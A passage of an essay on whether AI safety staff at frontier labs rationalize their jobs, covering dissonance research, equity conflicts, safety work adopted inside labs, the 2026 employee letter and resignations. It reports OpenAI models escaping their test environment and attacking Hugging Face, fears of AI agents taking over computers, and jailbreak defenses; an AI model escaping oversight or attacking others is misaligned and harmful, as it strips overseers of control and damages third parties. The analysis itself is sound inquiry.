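The reminder did make students feel freer, but it made no difference to their opinions. The comparison between students who could refuse and those who had orders was supposed to show dissonance. Support for the policy averaged 2.60 in the first group and 2.66 in the second, a standardized difference (d) of −0.03, where a d of 1 means the groups' averages are one standard deviation apart.

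Students who had written about other topics averaged 2.14, so arguing for the policy did seem to make people like it slightly more (d = 0.26). Those who argued against their own opinion also reported more discomfort and inner conflict, as Festinger would have expected. But among the students who could refuse, the most uncomfortable liked the policy less, and Vaidis and colleagues found no evidence that discomfort had caused the shift. Perhaps people who spend five minutes thinking up reasons for higher fees find some of them convincing.

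Critics objected that even the students given orders felt moderately free to refuse, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that the comparison groups in nine earlier studies had felt even freer, and those researchers had still reported support for the theory. They agreed that they hadn't disproved the theory and had only cast doubt on one popular way of testing it. They also worried that almost any result can be made to fit the theory, because a person whose attitude doesn't change may have eased the discomfort in some way that nobody measured.

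### When a choice only looks like a change of mind

In another standard experiment, people rank some items, choose between two of them, and then rank all the items again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall. Psychologists long took this as evidence that people persuade themselves that they chose well.

Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences have changed. A first ranking is a rough measure of what someone likes, and their choice gives more information about their tastes. Suppose Jane and John both rank one item seventh and another ninth, but Jane then chooses the seventh-ranked item and John the ninth. They probably had different tastes all along, so their later rankings should differ too.

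Suppose, for example, that 100 people hurriedly rank a mug seventh and a poster ninth. If they had ranked the items carefully, 75 of them would have put the mug sixth and the poster tenth, and the other 25 would have put the poster sixth and the mug tenth. Everyone then chooses the item they really prefer and ranks the items again, carefully.

Among the 75 who chose the mug, the mug rises one place and the poster falls one, a total movement of 2 places. Among the 25 who chose the poster, the poster rises three places and the mug falls three, a total of 6. The average movement in favor of the chosen item is therefore 3 places, even though nobody has changed their mind and, across the whole group, the mug still averages seventh and the poster ninth.

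Chen and Risen then ran experiments in which people made both rankings before they chose. The chosen items still appeared to rise, although the choice couldn't have caused this, because people hadn't made it yet.

*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, by Alós-Ferrer and Shi, showed that the theorem behind Chen and Risen's argument is wrong as stated, though part of it can be recovered. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 later experiments designed to avoid the problem Chen and Risen raised, with 2,191 participants in total, and still found a moderate effect (d = 0.40). But *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) found no such effect in a large online experiment on decisions about risk.

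People's opinions probably move somewhat toward what they have chosen or argued for. The evidence that discomfort causes this movement is much weaker, and the predicted effect of free choice did not appear in the largest test. The experiments also concerned matters such as tuition fees and household goods, and no participant had moved to another city for a job or told friends that the job might help save the world. The effect could be larger when so much is at stake, or smaller because people think harder. The research gives us a reason to look for convenient beliefs among lab employees, but we can't use it to establish that a particular employee has one.

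### Do insiders play down the danger?

Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith both estimated the risk at 10 percent or more. This is some evidence that safety staff don't commonly ease the clash in the most obvious way, by deciding that AI isn't very dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported that Joe Benton, then still at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

According to Coxon's post, which Axios quoted, many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear to their colleagues. This counts against the idea that they are denying the danger, since people in denial might sound most relaxed in private. Marks's remark that senior employees tend to be more worried also counts against the idea that denial grows the longer people stay, though seniority isn't the same as time at the company.

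This evidence comes from a few outspoken people. An employee who had persuaded themselves that the risk was 10 percent rather than 40 would also still sound alarmed, and others at the labs may well have stopped worrying. But denial is a poor explanation for those who give the "influence from inside" rationale, because they nearly always begin by saying how dangerous AI is.

They could still have reduced the dissonance by adding a belief, either that the race will go on without them or that they can influence how their lab competes. Someone who holds both beliefs doesn't need to play down the danger. Fear becomes a reason to stay, as it did for the officials Hirschman described. An employee can then raise their estimate of the risk from 10 to 30 percent and feel more committed to the job.

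This makes the added belief very convenient, but people who had weighed the evidence correctly could believe the same thing. Discomfort can also push the other way. Someone who turned down a lab's offer, and a great deal of money with it, will find the decision easier to live with if they believe insiders achieve nothing, so they may be as tempted to underestimate an insider's influence as insiders are to overestimate it.

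### How to recognize a convenient belief

A belief someone holds for comfort should respond to evidence differently from one they reached by reasoning. One can look for this difference, although most of the evidence is inside the labs.

| What to observe | Sound reasoning | Easing the clash |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in one's influence after accepting the job | Follows what the lab actually adopts | Rises before the person has achieved anything |
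| Repeated failure to change the lab | Confidence falls | Confidence holds, or the person finds a new reason to stay |
| Conditions for leaving | Change only when the person can point to a new fact | Loosen as the lab gets close to breaking them |
| The same argument from an employee of a rival lab | The person accepts it on the same terms | The person calls it an excuse |

A calculation shows how much repeated failure should matter. Suppose a new employee thinks the lab is equally likely to be receptive, adopting 20 percent of safety proposals like theirs, or unreceptive, adopting 5 percent. They would put the chance of adoption at 12.5 percent, the average of the two. The lab then rejects ten proposals in a row.

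A receptive lab would reject all ten proposals about 11 percent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power), and an unreceptive one about 60 percent of the time. The employee should now put the chance that the lab is receptive at only 15 percent, since 11 / (11 + 60) is about 0.15. Their estimate of the chance of adoption should fall to about 7 percent. In the earlier example of the researcher with a test for deceptive models, the job broke even at 8 percent, so these ten rejections would be enough to make it no longer worth keeping.

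An employee who is as confident after the tenth rejection as on the first day isn't learning from the rejections, unless they always expected one success in a hundred attempts and thought that one success would justify the rest. Ten failures should hardly trouble such a person, but they need to have made that argument at the start. It is a bad sign if they began by expecting to win fairly often and adopted the long-shot argument only after losing.

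A change of reasons is harder to interpret. An employee may join to do research, find that nobody uses it, and decide that their real value is in arguing in meetings. When the meetings go badly, they may say that somebody has to be present as a witness. Each reason could be good, and people do discover uses for a job that they hadn't foreseen. But it is suspicious if they conclude every time that they should stay. It would help to ask the employee which discovery would have led them to leave.

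### The people who already believed

Comparisons between researchers inside and outside the labs have the problem that Chen and Risen identified. Researchers who think they can influence a lab are more likely to join one, so insiders will believe in their influence more than outsiders do, even if working there doesn't change their beliefs.

In a hypothetical group of 100 safety researchers, 40 think an insider can change a lab and 60 don't. Thirty of the believers take lab jobs, as do 6 of the doubters, perhaps for the experience. Believers then make up 83 percent of the researchers inside the labs (30 of 36) and 16 percent of those outside (10 of 64). Nobody has changed their mind, but a visitor might conclude that the labs had converted their staff.

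If 3 of the 6 doubters leave within a year, the share of believers inside rises to 91 percent. Belief then appears to grow the longer people stay, even though no one has changed their mind. The same sorting could help produce the pattern Marks described, if less worried people see less reason to seek senior safety jobs.

To find out whether the job changes people's beliefs, researchers would have to ask the same people about them before and after they join. Joe Carlsmith's published estimates come close to this for one person. In his 2021 *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he put the chance of such AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent. He raised it to more than 10 percent the following year, and gave a double-digit figure again in November 2025, shortly before he started at Anthropic.

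These figures don't all measure the same thing, but his stated fear rose well before he had a lab job to justify, so it is hard to argue that he talked himself out of the danger to take the job. The figures don't show whether his belief in his own usefulness, which is the suspected rationalization, changed after he accepted the offer.

In a better study, researchers would ask everyone who reached a lab's final round of interviews how serious the risk is and how much an employee can change. A year later, the researchers would ask the same questions of the candidates the lab narrowly hired and those it narrowly rejected. Both groups had wanted the job, so if belief in employees' influence rose much more among those who got it, self-selection would be a poor explanation. The researchers would still have to check whether the new employees had learned something true.

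### Why high pay points to self-interest

Cognitive dissonance is a strange explanation for the beliefs of very well-paid people. In Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, students who were paid more changed their opinions less, because the money was reason enough for what they had done. One commenter on Joe Carlsmith's announcement put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. An employee with an offer like that can justify the job by the pay alone, without believing that the work helps save the world.

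By this reasoning, people who suffer for their work and get little in return should justify it to themselves most strongly. That describes poorly paid campaigners or nonprofit researchers better than it describes frontier lab staff.

Dissonance theory could still apply to well-paid researchers, because many people in AI safety would be ashamed to think they had joined a dangerous enterprise for money. They can't use pay as an excuse, and a large salary may make their discomfort worse. This is plausible, but it illustrates Sleegers and colleagues' worry that the theory can fit any result. If both low and high pay can lead people to exaggerate their influence, we can't tell from pay whether dissonance is the cause.

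A simpler account, based on self-interest, predicts that the more people stand to lose by leaving, the more they will want to believe they should stay. They needn't feel any discomfort. They may just read arguments for leaving more carefully than arguments for staying. With equity as valuable as Anthropic's, even a slight bias could matter.

The relevant measure of pay is how much more the lab offers than the person's next-best job. A researcher from a nonprofit may multiply their income by joining, while a trader from a hedge fund may gain nothing. If financial gain strengthens the belief in being inside, the former nonprofit researcher should hold it more strongly than the former trader. Dissonance theory, in its original form, predicts the reverse. The public listing allows another test, because employees can sell their shares and put the money elsewhere. As they do, those whose confidence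 depended on the share price should become more willing to doubt the company.

Pay gives all employees a reason to stay, including those who think talk of extinction is silly, so it doesn't explain why worried employees settle on the "influence from inside" argument. Self-interest also doesn't require self-deception, since a person can want the money, say so, and still judge the risk correctly.

### Whether to take the shares

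A reader commenting on Joe Carlsmith's announcement asked why he was comfortable accepting equity when he would be helping to judge the character of Anthropic's models. The reader thought a basic precaution was to make sure he would not personally lose huge sums if he concluded that further training or release was unsafe.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. If people who influence a lab's decisions hold its shares, choosing safety can cost them money, and dropping out of the race could cost them a lot. He worried that equity might bias what employees believe, or give them a financial reason to do something bad for the world. Refusing equity would solve much of the problem, though he noted that a cash salary can also make people afraid to cause trouble.

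He decided to accept the shares for now, if he stayed long enough for them to vest. He wanted to be able to donate, and thought many effective altruists should be glad that some Anthropic employees had kept their equity for that reason. He also cared about security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and helping his family. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He planned to keep thinking about the decision, and to give up the equity if he later decided he should.

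He was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. A lab could pay all its staff in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash at the same total value. If labs did neither and only safety staff felt obliged to take large pay cuts, researchers who care about both safety and money might choose capabilities work instead. This is a fair objection to a general rule, but a weaker reason for one prominent person to keep his shares.

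Another Anthropic employee, who held equity, thought it had little effect on their decisions. They didn't notice it influencing them when they argued internally for things that would cost the company money. They thought it contributed "a tiny tiny fraction" compared with other sources of bias, including their social environment, a stable high-status job, the fear of hurting people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know.

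A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence that it is absent. The employee accepted that outsiders had no particular reason to take their word for it. The rest of the employee's list has the same problem, since someone who can't detect how their shares influence them may not be able to tell whether their friends influence them more.

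Some participants argued that owning shares could make an employee more persuasive inside the company, because colleagues would see that the speaker stood to lose money too. That seems right for an employee who argues for caution. An employee addressing the public is probably more persuasive without shares, since many people already suspect that warnings about extinction are good for business.

Employees who pledge their equity to charity still want the shares to be worth as much as possible. One employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half their equity to charity, and said that the company would match such gifts, at three to one for relatively early staff. With a three-to-one match, every $1 million they give produces $4 million for causes they care about. For a committed altruist, that could be a stronger reason to want the company to succeed than a private fortune.

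### The effect of colleagues

The employee who worried more about colleagues than about shares had some support from experts consulted by 80,000 Hours, who warned that people should always assume their working environment affects them psychologically. Someone might come to think safety matters less because everyone around them thinks so, without hearing an argument they would have accepted beforehand. In 2023, 80,000 Hours thought this was becoming less of a problem because the leading labs seemed increasingly concerned about the risks.

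Worried colleagues can also shift people's beliefs. In a team where everyone thinks that AI may cause extinction and that their lab is the best place to prevent it, a newcomer is under pressure to agree with both claims. Unlike denial, this pressure to conform explains why so many insiders are both very afraid of AI and very confident that they should be at the lab. It would also affect someone who felt no discomfort about the job.

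Campaigners and nonprofit researchers also have colleagues, who may be just as united in thinking that lab jobs are useless. The pressure at a lab is more concerning because the people under it help make the decisions. It also bears directly on the inside rationale, which assumes that a newcomer will influence the lab more than the lab influences the newcomer. A commenter on one of Elmore's posts suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone.

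That doesn't prove safety staff are mistaken. They could be the persuasive minority, and a good safety test can change what a lab does without changing anyone's opinion. But someone who joins a company of several thousand people should expect to hear their colleagues' views far more often than the colleagues hear theirs.

People who take these jobs can partly protect themselves. 80,000 Hours suggests that researchers save enough to cover six to twelve months and consider spending part of the working week with an outside safety group. The commenter on Elmore's post suggested that they live well below a lab salary and announce in advance the "red lines" at which they would leave. A public promise is harder to revise quietly, although a person can still argue about whether the company has crossed the line.

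Joe Carlsmith worried that Anthropic might be something of an echo chamber. He planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with the company, but he didn't want to promise never to move closer to his colleagues' views, because they might be right. Before he started, he wrote that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic seemed to be, and that he would probably push harder for regulation. If those differences disappear, he and his readers can ask what he learned that changed his mind.

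## What safety staff have and have not changed from inside

A lab may readily adopt its safety researchers' ideas when they require little sacrifice and ignore them when they require a lot. Those researchers would have some influence, but not the kind that could stop a dangerous release. Joe Carlsmith distrusts stories in which a lab cripples itself to do the right thing. Each change credited to safety staff therefore raises the questions of what the company gave up and whether it would have made the change without them.

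### Methods that labs put into their products

The best-documented successes are technical. In early 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes the defense against jailbreaks that Karnofsky cites as a model of cheap safety work. The classifiers are separate AI models that read what users type and what Claude writes back, and block the exchange if it looks like help with something like a chemical weapon. Researchers train them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

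The team tried 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts on a version of Claude. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed and made Claude refuse very slightly more harmless requests. Anthropic used classifiers of this kind on Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. By January 2026, its researchers had a new design that added only about 1 percent.

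This is close to the ideal case for the inside rationale. The researchers needed access to the company's systems and colleagues in many departments to connect the classifiers to the product, calm customers who were blocked by mistake and decide who could have an exemption. An outside researcher could have invented the method but could hardly have done the other work.

A company also has selfish reasons to keep its chatbot from helping with a chemical attack, so Anthropic might have built similar classifiers without any worried employees, though perhaps later or less thoroughly. The classifiers mainly protect against people who misuse a model, and much less against a model with dangerous aims of its own, which many safety researchers fear most.

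Google DeepMind has a comparable case. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Kramár, Engels and colleagues, covers probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. The researchers wanted to catch people using Gemini for cyberattacks, but existing probes did badly on very long prompts. They designed better ones and found that combining a probe with a second language model gave accurate results with little compute. This work helped Google put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. Google gave up little by adopting them, because probes take so little compute to run.

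Another group at Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues, reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehavior to about zero on a test made of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped. Carlsmith had wondered how much such a constitution could achieve, and this result is modestly encouraging.

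When the researchers instead trained a model on cases resembling the test, it scored better on the test but no better in separate audits, so a good score can mean very little. The advice-giving method is more promising because it carried over to situations unlike the training, but nobody can yet test whether it would do so in a model much smarter than people.

Customers also want a model that resists tampering and behaves well. These cases show that safety researchers can get good work adopted when it suits the business. A harder test of their influence is whether they can get work adopted when it doesn't suit the business.

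### A warning that would have slowed a release

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives in 2026 because they thought the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They worried that OpenAI couldn't judge how advanced the models were or keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said the company added no safeguards.

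Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organizations. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company took every safety concern seriously but needed to improve faster. By then OpenAI had slowed some of its research, paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

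OpenAI eventually accepted a significant delay, but only after its models had attacked another company. Employees had asked for better monitoring early enough for the company to act before the attack, and providing it would have been a much smaller sacrifice than the delay. We can't know whether it would have prevented the attack.

One refusal doesn't show how often executives refuse. Employees whose warnings succeed have no reason to show their emails to a reporter, so the public will hear mostly about failures. But Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) suggests the problem went beyond one hurried release, since staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

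### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, to be led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how to align AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date".

OpenAI's promise of computing power to its safety team was smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of what the company had secured by mid-2023, spread over four years, and nothing that it obtained later. If, hypothetically, OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and went on to acquire another 900, the team would be entitled to 20 units out of 1,000, or 2 percent of the total. The promise had looked like an extraordinary victory for safety researchers because the chips they use can't also train the next product.

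Even so, OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept the promise. In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that executives had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it and said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

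The promise may still have been sincere. ChatGPT's success had left the company short of chips, and a new team may not be able to use a huge allocation immediately. OpenAI had four years to keep the promise and could have made up the shortfall later, but that became much harder to believe once the team no longer existed.

OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power to the team, so a researcher who joined in 2023 because of the pledge had good evidence that the company would support the work. That evidence turned out to be misleading. The team published research, including experiments on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, but it couldn't enforce the pledge, and outsiders couldn't see how the company divided its chips.

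### The removal and return of Sam Altman

Sutskever was also one of the four directors who removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive on November 17, 2023. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and was supposed to put humanity's interests ahead of investors'. Formally, it had the kind of power that people worried about AI hope for. The directors said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave few details.

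Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for jobs Microsoft had offered them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the removal. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

It isn't clear that safety was the main issue when OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman, though people often describe the outcome as a defeat for safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. Lawyers who reviewed the events for the new board concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

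The employees' motives were mixed as well. Many were loyal to Altman, angry at a board that wouldn't explain itself, or afraid that the company would collapse. They also had money at stake, because Altman's removal put in doubt a sale of employees' shares that OpenAI had been arranging at a valuation of about $86 billion.

Whatever their reasons, the employees forced the people who legally controlled the company to back down in less than a week. They combined voice with a believable threat of exit, as Hirschman would have advised. This is the clearest case of staff power at a frontier lab, and most of the staff used that power to bring back the chief executive. A safety team that wanted to slow the company down could not have made the same threat, because it would have been a small minority and the people building the models would have stayed.

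### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they might be and set out the protections each level required. If a model reached a level before the protections were ready, Anthropic was supposed to hold it back or pause training. Safety staff had not won a potentially more expensive commitment at any lab.

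Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea before joining Anthropic, says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted companies to set targets they would be embarrassed to miss, and regulators to have something they could later require. He also hoped people would come to agree on which AI abilities were dangerous. The early proposal let a company continue if reckless rivals were rushing ahead, as long as it admitted what it was doing. But many people took Anthropic's policy as a promise to stop.

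The policy did change how people at Anthropic worked. Karnofsky believes that the company would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without a policy like this. The researchers who built the classifiers prioritized them largely because of the policy, and employees in other departments knew that the company's leaders had publicly committed to the goal.

In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer show convincingly that its newest model posed a low risk of helping people make dangerous weapons, so it activated its third level of protections. These included limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to steal a model. The company also published a report explaining its safeguards. When employees later proposed to weaken a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next report.

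Karnofsky isn't sure all this was the best use of people's time. He thinks the focus on stolen models may have drawn attention away from duller security work.

The next level, which people understood to require protection against government-backed thieves, was much harder to reach. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would need it within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or accepting restrictions that would slow the company about as much.

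In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0, which removed the implied commitment to pause unilaterally. The new policy separates what the industry should do from what Anthropic plans to do. The company must publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks its models pose, with some outside review. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

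Critics say the policy had been getting weaker for some time. Anthropic had dropped a commitment to define the next level of safeguards before training models that reached the current one. About a week before activating the third level, it also narrowed the security requirement so that its safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

Karnofsky had pushed for the 2026 change for about a year and led the work on the new version. He argues that the old rule was distorting the company's judgment. If employees concluded that a model had reached the next level, the company might have to stop, at enormous cost and with little benefit to the public if its rivals carried on. This put employees under great pressure to conclude that the model hadn't reached that level. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but says he felt the pressure himself.

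This is a good argument against the old rule, since a safety test is of little use if nobody can accept failing it. But it is also discouraging for people who hope to bind a lab from inside. Anthropic probably has more people in senior positions who worry about safety than any of its rivals, yet it gave up its most demanding commitment as the time to honor it approached.

The timing only partly supports the view, which opponents of lab jobs may hold, that Anthropic changed Karnofsky after he joined. The exception for reckless rivals dates from 2023, well before he joined full-time, and in July 2025 he was already warning people not to treat such policies as ironclad. But he also says he would have wanted a much less ambitious policy at the start if he had thought then as he does now.

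Karnofsky certainly had influence, because he led the rewrite of one of the most important safety documents at a frontier lab. Whether he made people safer depends partly on whether employees will work as hard to avoid embarrassment as they did when the company might have had to stop training. He is fairly optimistic but admits the question is open.

Anthropic had already moved away from another, unwritten form of restraint. At least two early investors had understood from Dario Amodei, its chief executive, that the company would not release models more capable than its rivals'. In March 2024, it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on what competitors offered. Some employees later described the restraint as a general intention, not a commitment. An employee who had joined because of it would have had no written policy to cite when it ended.

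### What the letter of July 2026 asked for

"Pacing the Frontier" was an attempt by employees to use their influence together. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including staff at Meta and at smaller labs such as Thinking Machines. In akrolsmir's saved copy of the list, 267 of them are anonymous. Fortune reported that the total was above 1,300 by September.

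They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that the technology could then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They wanted a US-backed international effort to develop the tools for slowing it down.

The signatories' employers gave up almost nothing by agreeing, because the letter contained no demands of the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within about a day. The letter is also hard to describe as pressure on management, because so many managers signed it. thezvi lists Amodei among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer.

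Both companies had taken a similar position in June. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic called for the option of a slowdown but argued that a lab that paused alone would only change who was in the lead. About a week later, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international organization that could slow development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Employees may have helped persuade the companies in private, but the July letter came too late to have caused either position.

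An earlier letter in 2026 asked employers for a greater sacrifice. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees had urged their companies not to loosen restrictions on military uses of AI. Anthropic had refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk". The refusal is evidence that a lab's leaders will sometimes accept serious consequences on principle. But OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, despite their employees' objections.

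Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, complained of "softpedaling" in the July letter. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, officials would close it immediately. thezvi replied that the cautious wording had allowed so many people to sign. Both points seem right. The letter gained the support of several companies' leaders, and in return it asked for little that they didn't already want.

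### From the letter to the White House accord

Several things happened in quick succession in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order that leads to a voluntary federal review of frontier models |
| June | Anthropic and then OpenAI call for the ability to slow AI development |
| July | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face |
| July 28 | Lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
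| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| September 12–13 | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| November | Amodei proposes principles for a law |

The letter came about a week after the Hugging Face attack became public, when far more people were paying attention than a month earlier. The day after the letter appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios. Either the letter or the attack could have prompted the remark, and OpenAI had already proposed something similar in June.

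Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the letter and wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a group of AI agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over computers across the entire internet.

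Amodei proposed that labs give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and said Anthropic would do so whatever its rivals did. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, followed by an attempt at a global agreement. Anthropic could not bring about either agreement alone.

His employees may have influenced him. He took his title from their letter, and several of his researchers had publicly backed Coxon's warning days before. But he cited events as his reasons, and Anthropic was already moving in this direction. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, had asked for a law requiring labs to use independent evaluators. The main changes in September were the closer access and the call to slow down now, rather than just prepare for a slowdown.

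The public was also more alarmed than before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had given similar warnings since 2023 and attracted much less attention. By September 2026, 64 percent of Americans in one poll opposed building data centers rapidly, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk from AI "scary as hell". Lichtenberg also warns that an idea can spread through repetition, whether or not it is true.

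If Lichtenberg is right about the timing, the insiders' warnings mattered more in 2026 partly because people outside the labs had become angry about something else. This supports campaigners such as Elmore, who think public pressure is what moves companies and governments. Insiders still matter, since an angry public needs somebody who can explain what the labs are doing.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years criticizing technology executives' manifestos, thinks companies' self-interest deserves more attention. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. He also doubts that evaluators will achieve much unless a government can punish the companies they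 inspect, as it can punish banks.

A slowdown that applies to everyone suits the company in front. If its nearest rival is three months behind and both slow to half speed, the rival will need six months to reach the leader's current position. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But the leader's advantage can't explain why Altman and Elon Musk also responded favorably, since the slowdown would hold their companies in place behind Anthropic. They may have shared Amodei's fears, or seen little risk in praising a plan that nobody could yet enforce.

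On September 29, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it sets out four layers of checks, with roles for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The companies are to police themselves, although the text leaves room for later laws. Amodei called it only "a start".

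Public alarm and company interest did more to bring about the accord than the employees' letter did. A run of security failures had pressed the government to respond, and the companies got an agreement that let them carry on. The administration's reviews of new models also began with the June order, before the employees wrote their letter. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups complained that this review process was confidential. The signatories of the July letter had wanted tools for slowing AI internationally, which the accord doesn't provide.

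The employees did get something close to a first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by November the White House had moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei now wanted a law limiting how fast AI can improve itself. It is hard to say how much of this the employees caused, because many other people were asking for similar things by then.

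Inside pressure can also work through a company's self-interest. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has a reason to want to believe this, but it is plausible when talent is scarce. It also means people can have some influence without working at a lab, by refusing a job and explaining why.

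Amodei also wrote in November that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe it could not do so safely. Nine months earlier, the company had removed the rule that might have forced it to pause. Its employees now have to rely on its leaders to recognize when that point has come and to stop while rivals continue.

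## Resignations and dismissals, 2020 to 2026

The inside rationale includes a promise to leave if the job no longer does good, which employees can do even if their company doesn't stop. Between 2020 and 2026, several well-known people left OpenAI and Anthropic and explained why in public. They wrote for an audience, mostly after deciding to leave, so their stated reasons may make the decisions seem simpler than they were, and are harder to check than where they went next.

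### The founders of Anthropic

The employees who left OpenAI around December 2020 to start Anthropic had unusual influence over the company. Dario Amodei, its vice president of research until that month, set the direction of its research with Ilya Sutskever and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. The others included his sister Daniela, who was vice president of safety and policy, the policy director Jack Clark, and Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability.

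Safety researchers at OpenAI had some success in influencing the lab from inside. Some of them helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, and in 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months because of worries about misuse.

Amodei's explanation for leaving OpenAI was more about who was in charge than about any one decision. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he thought it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and that people who had their own should carry it out with colleagues they trusted. He also said that, contrary to what many people believed, the group had not left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft.

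OpenAI announced that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, and said it supported the move. That project became Anthropic, which now sells one of the main rivals to OpenAI's products.

The founders gave up on steering OpenAI, but they still believed that people who feared AI should help build it. Their departure gave worried researchers at OpenAI another lab to go to, which made a threat to leave more believable. It also gave OpenAI another competitor, and many of those researchers now cite competition as the reason for hurrying.

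Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, left in January 2021 and founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, to do more theoretical research. Its evaluation team later became METR. More than five years after leaving OpenAI, he announced that he was joining its nonprofit safety team.

### Three exits from OpenAI in the spring of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance team in 2022 and worked partly on forecasting AI progress. By his account, he urged Sam Altman to "pivot to safety" by putting more effort into managing risks and less into making models more powerful. Altman seemed to agree, but Kokotajlo saw little change. He left in April 2024 and wrote online that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person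 can.

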